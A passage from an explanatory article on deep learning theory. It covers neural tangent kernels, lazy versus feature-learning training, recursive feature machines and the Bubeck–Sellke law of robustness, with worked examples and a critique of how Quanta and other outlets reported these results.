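At time 1 the errors are about (0.21, −0.16). The error on the second example starts at zero and becomes negative because lowering the output on the first example also lowers it on the second. Both errors then go to zero.

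The same equations give the prediction for a new input. Suppose the network's output starts at 0 everywhere and the targets are −1 and 0, which produces the starting errors above. After training, the prediction is

$$f(x) = k^\top H^{-1} y,$$

where $k$ lists the new input's similarities to the two examples. Here $H^{-1}y = (-2/3, 1/3)$. A new input with similarities 1 and 0.5 therefore gets the prediction −2/3 + 1/6 = −0.5. This is a kernel machine fitted exactly to the data. If the network does not start at zero, the prediction also contains a random remnant of the starting function, which Arora and colleagues suppressed by multiplying the network's output by a small number. Quanta's phrase "exactly equivalent" skips this detail.

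### Convergence and good predictions

Quanta named convergence as the most important outcome and explained it well. A network's loss is a complicated function of its parameters, and gradient descent could get stuck. But the squared error is a simple bowl as a function of the network's outputs, and with a fixed kernel, gradient descent reaches the bottom as long as all the kernel's eigenvalues are positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that they are positive for inputs on a sphere and a broad class of nonlinear functions. At about the same time, Simon Du's group and several others proved that very wide but finite networks reach zero training error. Quanta presented all this work as analysis of infinite networks, which understates the results for finite networks.

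But an earlier passage in the article went further, suggesting that researchers were learning from the equivalence why networks converge "to solutions that generalize well to unseen data". Convergence can't show why networks generalize, because the argument never uses the fact that the labels are correct. The network would also converge if the labels were random. The prediction also depends on the kernel as well as the training data. If we change the kernel in the example only at the new input, making that input's similarities 0.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 0.5, training proceeds exactly as before and ends with the same perfect fit, but the new prediction is 0 instead of −0.5.

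Good predictions require a kernel that suits the task. A bound on the test error by Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu, cited in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), grows with the square root of $y^\top H^{-1} y / n$. For the two examples above, $y^\top H^{-1} y$ is 2/3 if both labels are 1, but 2 if the labels are 1 and −1. The bound is lower when inputs that are similar under the kernel have similar labels.

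The eigenvalues also determine what the network learns first. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. Error along the first component, which is almost the same for every digit, therefore shrinks about forty times as fast as error along the next. Components with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier, so stopping training early can leave much of the noise unlearned. Quanta left out this result, which helps explain why networks generalize.

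### Testing the kernel against real networks

"If we establish absolute, complete equivalence," Mikhail Belkin told Quanta, "then I think it would kind of change the whole game." Chiyuan Zhang doubted whether the equivalence extends to practical networks, whose parameters can change a great deal in training. Researchers had been testing the equivalence for almost three years when the article appeared.

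Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the tangent kernel can stay nearly constant during training even if a model isn't wide. Consider a model with a single parameter, $f = \alpha(w^2 - 1)$, that starts at $w = 1$ and is trained to output 1. If $\alpha = 1$, $w$ must rise to about 1.41, and the tangent kernel, which is proportional to $w^2$, doubles. If $\alpha = 100$, $w$ only has to reach about 1.005, and the kernel grows by 1%. Chizat and colleagues called the second behaviour lazy training, and proved that nearly any smooth model behaves this way if its output starts near zero and has a large enough multiplier. Networks with the usual random starting weights also become lazy as all their layers widen.

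They then trained image networks on CIFAR-10 in both ways. The lazy versions did far worse, partly because they had not learned their training data. The lazy VGG-11 got only 61.0% of its training images right, and the lazy ResNet 55.0%. Some eigenvalues were so small that the corresponding errors hardly shrank. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the exact kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image) and solving the equations directly.

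| Study | Network | Lazy network or exact kernel, test accuracy | Ordinary trained network, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat and colleagues | Wide VGG-11 | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| Chizat and colleagues | Wide ResNet | 56.7% | 91.0% |
| Arora and colleagues | 11 layers, with pooling | 77.43% | 82.92% |
| Arora and colleagues | 4 layers, no pooling | 65.52% | 60.20% |
| Arora and colleagues | 21 layers, no pooling | 64.09% | 75.57% |

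Pooling here means averaging the last layer's features over the whole image. The 77.43% was the kernels' best score, about ten points above the previous record for a fixed kernel. Without pooling, the kernel beat the shallower networks but fell well behind the deepest one. Arora and colleagues had switched off data augmentation and other standard techniques that help ordinary networks.

So the kernel accounts for much, but not all, of what simple image networks can do. Quanta's article presented doubt about the kernel explanation only as Zhang's opinion. It also quoted Du, who had co-written the study that measured the gap, on why theorists were excited.

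### Infinite networks that learn features

Arora and colleagues took the gap as evidence that finite width has benefits. Yang and Hu (2020) explained it better in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They argued that the kernel limit prevents feature learning, the change in a network's internal representation during training. If the neurons barely change, the features stay essentially as random as they were at the start. This is a serious failing in a theory of modern AI, because pretraining depends on learning features from one large task and reusing them in others.

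An infinite network doesn't have to behave this way. If we replace $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $1/m$ in the formula for one hidden layer and multiply the learning rate by $m$, each weight moves by an amount that does not shrink as the layer grows, while the total change in the output remains moderate. Yang and Hu studied a family of such scalings for networks of any depth and proved that every scaling with a stable, nontrivial limit either lets the features change or reduces training to a fixed kernel, but not both. The standard scaling leads to a kernel because its learning rate has to shrink with width to keep training stable. They proposed the maximal update parametrization, which lets every layer learn as much as it can without becoming unstable.

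One test used Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. The representations of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but cities separated from states in the feature-learning limit. The infinite feature-learning network also did better on word analogies than either the kernel or finite networks, and the finite networks approached its score as they widened. The same happened when networks learned handwritten characters from a few examples. These results contradict the idea that finite width was itself the advantage, at least on those two tasks.

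The work also lets engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and transfer them to a large one, where trial and error would be too expensive. The deep learning theorist Jamie Simon told Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, that developers used the technique a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era".

### Kernel machines that learn features

Belkin, meanwhile, looked for a way to give kernel machines the missing ability. With Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and others, Belkin introduced the recursive feature machine in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), which appeared in a journal in 2024. As *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) sets out, the algorithm repeats two steps. It fits an ordinary kernel machine, then uses the gradients of the fitted function with respect to the inputs to change how the kernel measures distance:

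$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top, \qquad \text{distance}^2 = (x - x')^\top M\, (x - x').$$

In practice the algorithm often uses a power of $M$, such as its square root, and *xRFM* (2025) reports that it typically runs for ten rounds or fewer. Suppose the first fit has the gradient (3, 0.3) everywhere, so the first input matters ten times as much as the second. In the next round, using $M$ itself, a difference of 1 in the first input adds 9 to the squared distance and the same difference in the second adds only 0.09, so the kernel machine has learned to rely mainly on the first input.

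Radhakrishnan, Belkin and colleagues found that the first layer of a trained network emphasizes nearly the same directions as $M$. Theorists have only partly explained this match. The method has also achieved state-of-the-art results on tabular data and, according to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026), has applications in monitoring and steering AI models.

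This partly fulfils Belkin's hope that kernels would help to explain networks. But it falls short of the complete equivalence he described to Quanta, because this kernel depends on the data and changes from round to round, while the neural tangent kernel in Jacot's theorem does neither.

### Theories of learning in 2026

Fixed kernels remain useful as solvable models. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived formulas for the training and test errors of many such models, including ones that resemble lazy networks. Their main idea is that the randomness of a finite training set acts like an additional ridge penalty. In the earlier example of linear regression with $g$ features per training example, when $g$ is above 1, the smallest-norm exact fit shrinks the true weights, on average,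 to $1/g$ of their size. With unlimited data, a ridge penalty of $g - 1$ would shrink them by the same factor. This hidden penalty is 1 at two features per example and zero at the interpolation threshold, where the error peaks.

Cengiz Pehlevan suggested in Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* that the same mechanism may explain why today's networks avoid overfitting. The headline is too confident, because the mathematics covers only models with fixed features. In the same article, Alexander Atanasov compared the field to astronomy after Kepler and before Newton, which had reliable laws but no theory of why they held. Atanasov and colleagues also found that a model's random choice of features can make it improve more slowly with additional data, even when it has far more parameters than examples.

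Theories without feature learning can sometimes describe networks that do learn features. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) applies such a theory to in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt. Models trained on a limited set of tasks can at first generalize to new tasks and later memorize the training tasks. The theory explains this by showing that a simplified version of the memorizing solution is close to the generalizing one, so a model passes near the generalizing solution on its way to the memorizing one. Transformers turned out to follow the same simplified solution, even though their features change.

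The broadest recent assessment is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), a group of fourteen that includes Arthur Jacot. They argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a mathematical theory of training that resembles physics and aims to predict typical behaviour instead of giving worst-case guarantees. They value the neural tangent kernel as a solvable model within this theory. The kernel accurately predicts test error for lazy networks, and there is evidence that fine-tuning a language model comes close to that condition. But it often overestimates how many examples an ordinary network needs. Because features do not change in this infinite-width limit, Simon and colleagues conclude that the limit "is not the right one to study".

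Simon and colleagues still expect infinite networks to be central to understanding practical ones. Many theorists, they write, believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. On this view, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, larger networks do better because the approximation improves, and finite size mainly saves data, memory and computing time. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that no other change to the network or its training could provide.

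## A theorem about size and robustness: Bubeck and Sellke

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which applies to networks of finite size, grew out of research on adversarial examples. These are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Bubeck and colleagues were trying to prove theorems about these examples in 2019 when, as he told Quanta Magazine, "scale imposed itself on us".

The theorem measures robustness, or smoothness, by the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest change of a function anywhere:

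$$\text{Lip}(f) = \max_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

Moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1 if the constant is 1, and by at most 2.8 if it is 28.

### The theorem

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered $n$ training examples, each with $d$ input numbers and a label between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with $p$ parameters. Their theorem has three conditions.

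The first concerns the parameters. None may be larger than some fixed power of $n$ and $d$, and a small change in the parameters must change the function only slightly. The second is isoperimetry, a property of the inputs. Every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ must stay close to its average on almost all inputs, in the sense that

$$P\big(|f(x) - \text{average of } f| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

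where $c$ is a constant of moderate size. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere behave this way. For example, the first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere can be anything from −1 to 1, but in 784 dimensions its typical size is only about 1/28. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, which might suit data with several classes.

The third condition is that the labels contain noise. Let $\sigma^2$ be its average variance. Someone who knew the true relation perfectly would still have a squared error of about $\sigma^2$ on the training data, so a function with a lower error has fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every function in the family with a training error of at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ satisfies

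$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ ignores constants and logarithms. About $n$ parameters are enough for an exact fit, but a smooth one, with a Lipschitz constant near 1, takes about $nd$.

The law fails without some version of the first and third conditions. If every label were 1, a constant function would fit perfectly with a Lipschitz constant of zero. And if parameters could be arbitrarily large, a single parameter could select from a vast set of smooth functions, at least one of which would fit the data. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that violates the law in this way.

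### Why a smooth fit needs so many parameters

Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and fix a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ in advance. Its average cannot be close to both labels. If the average is zero or less, the function has to rise at least 1 above it to match each +1. With $d = 784$ and $L = c = 1$, isoperimetry limits the chance that the function rises this far at a random input to $2e^{-392}$, or about $10^{-170}$. About half of the examples are labeled +1, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants.

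A family of $N$ such functions has $N$ chances to fit, so the probability that at least one succeeds is at most

$$N e^{-nd/L^2} = e^{\log N - nd/L^2}.$$

This is negligible unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A network can represent infinitely many functions, but by the first condition, rounding its parameters finely enough barely changes its outputs, so the proof only has to count networks with rounded parameters. If 1,000 values per parameter are enough, there are $1000^p$ functions to consider, and $\log N$ is about $7p$. A fit is therefore likely only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, or equivalently, if $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

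Real labels are only partly random. Bubeck and Sellke handled this case by showing that any function with an error below the noise level must correlate with the noise. They then used the same counting argument to show that such a correlation is unlikely.

They also showed that about $nd$ parameters are enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so one can place a smooth bump at each training input, make its height equal to the input's label, and have it fade to zero before it reaches any other input. This takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, which are the training data themselves.

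### Numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for several network sizes, ignoring constants, logarithms and the noise factor. The last two columns replace 784 with smaller dimensions, because images of digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images.

| Parameters | $d = 784$ | $d = 150$ | $d = 15$ |
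|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 ($p = n$) | 28 | 12.2 | 3.9 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 million | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 47 million ($p = 784n$) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Bubeck and Sellke took the effective dimension of MNIST to be between 15 and 150, which means a smooth fit would need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. They compared this with experiments in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks to withstand adversarial changes to MNIST digits. Accuracy on altered digits jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The estimate is closer to these figures than the classical rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the discussion "highly speculative". The theorem concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, while Madry's team measured accuracy on altered test images. They also limited how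 much each pixel could change, not the overall distance between the original and altered images.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke started from 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each and assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude smaller. They estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers were then training for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

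That conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. At that dimension, robustness would require only 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. But they warn that such estimates may not measure the dimension that matters for isoperimetry.

The ignored constants are also large. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved a version with every constant written out, including a factor of 1/512. With 60,000 parameters and $c = 1$, the guaranteed minimum for MNIST falls from 28 to about 0.03 at best. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so the true minimum may be much higher. For now, the theorem reliably describes how the required size grows with $n$ and $d$, but it is a poor guide to the size that any particular data set needs.

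### What Quanta got right and wrong

Rorvig's central statement in Quanta Magazine was correct. Smoothly fitting high-dimensional data takes about $n \times d$ parameters instead of $n$. The caveat about the wider importance of robustness was also sound. The article explained smoothness well, with the example that on a jagged curve, a slight change in one pixel's colour can change an image's classification from giraffe to gerbil.

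Bubeck and Sellke proved a theorem about the minimum size of a network and offered only a "partial theoretical explanation" for the use of large models. The headline's claim that they proved why bigger networks "do better" goes well beyond that.

The article also left out the condition that the bound applies only to networks that fit some of the noise. Engineers may therefore be able to avoid the bound by stopping training when the error falls to the noise level, as Bubeck and Sellke point out, citing supporting experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. Rorvig's word "mandatory" is therefore right for a network that smoothly memorizes noisy labels, but not for every robust network. Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not avoid the bound unless the original is exponentially large.

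There is a plain mistake in the geometry. Rorvig wrote that random points on a sphere are almost all "a full diameter away from each other". Only opposite points are a full diameter apart, and each point has just one opposite, so three points cannot all be that far from one another. For two points on a sphere of radius $r$,

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 = 2r^2 - 2\,x \cdot x'.$$

In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero and the distance is close to $\sqrt{2}\,r$, or about 71% of the diameter. In 784 dimensions most pairs are between 1.39 and 1.44 radii apart.

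The article then uses this separation to explain why a smooth fit needs many extra parameters. This is backwards, because separation makes a smooth fit easier by giving the function more room to change between one label and the next. The paper uses separation to show that about $nd$ parameters are enough, and isoperimetry to show that they are necessary. This error matters more than the wrong distance, because it gives readers a false reason for the main result.

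*Neural networks do better as they get bigger* (Gülen, 2022), published by the technology site Dataconomy, followed Quanta's article almost sentence by sentence and repeated the mistaken claim about the diameter. It also introduced new errors. Quanta described a network that mistakes a "barely modified" giraffe for a gerbil, but Gülen called the giraffe "extremely modified", which removes the point of the example. Gülen also wrote that Bubeck's team set out to "disprove" theorems, when the team had set out to prove them.

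Church (2022), in *Emerging trends*, cited both articles in a warning about judging scientific consensus from social media, which "can easily become an echo chamber" when several blogs promote the same paper. Church, a computational linguist at Northeastern University, did not identify any errors in either article. The criticism is fair to the rewrite, which added no reporting, but less fair to Quanta, which conducted its own interviews. Even so, both articles cover the same theorem, so they count as only one piece of evidence that bigger networks are better.

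### Is robustness a prerequisite for generalization?

Bubeck told Quanta that robustness seems to be a prerequisite for generalization. This goes further than the paper, where he and Sellke call the exact relation between their setting and generalization "a fantastic open problem".

They do prove that, for a family of functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, isoperimetry limits the gap between training and test error to about $L\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ (plus terms that shrink as $n$ grows). Smoothness therefore tightens the limit, but the limit loosens as the network grows. At $p = nd$, where the law first permits a smooth fit to noise, the limit is about $L$, which is too large to be useful. The limit cannot be small there, because a network that fits the noise has training error below $\sigma^2$, while test error on noisy labels cannot fall below $\sigma^2$.

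More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, extended this reasoning to inputs that an adversary can move by a distance $\rho$. If a function has training error $E$ on unaltered data, the gap between its adversarial training and test errors is at least

$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{E} + L\rho\big)^2.$$

If $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $L = 1$, $\rho = 0.1$ and the function fits the training data exactly, the gap is at least 0.24. A very smooth function that has memorized noise will perform much better on its training data than on new data, even under adversarial attack.

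The bump construction shows that robustness is not enough for generalization. It fits every training example smoothly, but almost every new input lies outside all the bumps and gets the output 0. Bubeck claimed only that robustness is necessary. There is evidence against that too, at least if robustness means a small Lipschitz constant. Image networks often predict well on ordinary photographs even though changes too small for a person to notice can make them misclassify the image. Bubeck may have had a weaker property in mind, such as stability under typical disturbances. But the theorem concerns the steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small.

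Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) provide a clearer case in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*. They studied random-feature models, two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns, and measured how strongly the output responds to a small proportional change in a new input. For many common activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside neurons), this sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, however many neurons the model has, if the inputs have enough dimensions. Yet these models reach their lowest test error when heavily overparameterized, so adding parameters can improve a model's predictions without making it robust.

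Bombari and colleagues obtained the opposite result for a neural tangent kernel model, the linear approximation that describes lazy training. If the activation function is even, giving the same output for $z$ and $-z$, sensitivity is at most about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, and the model becomes robust at close to the minimum size the law requires. In experiments on synthetic data, sensitivity kept falling with size for the even function $z^2$, but levelled off about ten times higher for tanh, which is not even. The difference was still visible on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Whether $nd$ parameters are enough for robustness therefore depends on the model.

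### Later versions of the law

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped this condition and proved a weaker lower bound of about $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any inputs in a bounded region. For MNIST, this bound falls to 1 at 60,000 parameters. They suggest that about $n$ parameters may therefore be enough for a robust fit in general, but their bound only allows for this and does not prove it.

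Wu and colleagues also proved that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$, no matter how many parameters the model has. As more examples fill the same region, some with different noise end up close together, and any function that fits them has to be steep. With enough data in few enough dimensions, no network can fit the noise smoothly. For 60,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is about 3 in ten dimensions but only 1.01 in 784.

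Other work has extended the original theorem. Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj first conjectured the law for two-layer networks with $m$ neurons and weights of any size, proposing that $\text{Lip}(f) \ge C\sqrt{n/m}$ for some constant $C$. Such a network has about $md$ parameters, so this matches $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Bubeck and Sellke's proof, however, needed bounded weights. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for activation functions made of straight pieces, such as $\max(0, z)$. Each such neuron bends the network's output along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore have only gentle bends, which limits the possible functions even when the weights are huge. Peter showed that the rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ also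 holds under a weaker condition than isoperimetry, and for some data in which successive examples depend on one another.

Classifiers need a different measure of robustness because their output jumps from one label to another. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) used the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted label changes. They proved that if a classifier fits noisy labels too closely, this average is at most about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ when $p \ge n$, apart from a term that shrinks as the dimension grows. The distance is therefore small when $p$ is close to $n$, and a large distance again requires about $nd$ parameters. This result assumes a finite set of classifiers and defines $p$ as the logarithm of their number. They extended it to networks with continuous parameters by using a stricter measure, the network's average confidence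 divided by its Lipschitz constant.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Von Berg and colleagues tested their prediction on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, and between 128 and 2,048 neurons per layer, to at least 99% training accuracy. They then searched for the smallest change to each image that altered the network's classification. The average size of this change rose with width and then levelled off. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

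In the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, test accuracy followed the same trend, which is consistent with Bubeck's view. But greater width increased both robustness and accuracy, so the experiment cannot show that robustness caused the better predictions. Test accuracy was also only about 50%, close to that of the plain networks in Zhang's experiments.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 much stronger classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They added coloured masks or objects to photographs, blurred or otherwise corrupted them, and also tested artistic renderings. They then measured how often each model misclassified these images. On average, this failure rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters, and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase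 in training images. Larger models had usually been trained on more images (correlation 0.59), so these figures do not separate the effects of model size and data.

Size was far from the only influence. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, slightly below the rates of two models trained on about 155 times as many images. Most of the changes were easy to see, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits the effect of the worst change of any given size. For tiny adversarial changes, Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger ImageNet models generally more robust. On CIFAR-10, robustness improved with model and data size but levelled off near 90% accuracy, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too.
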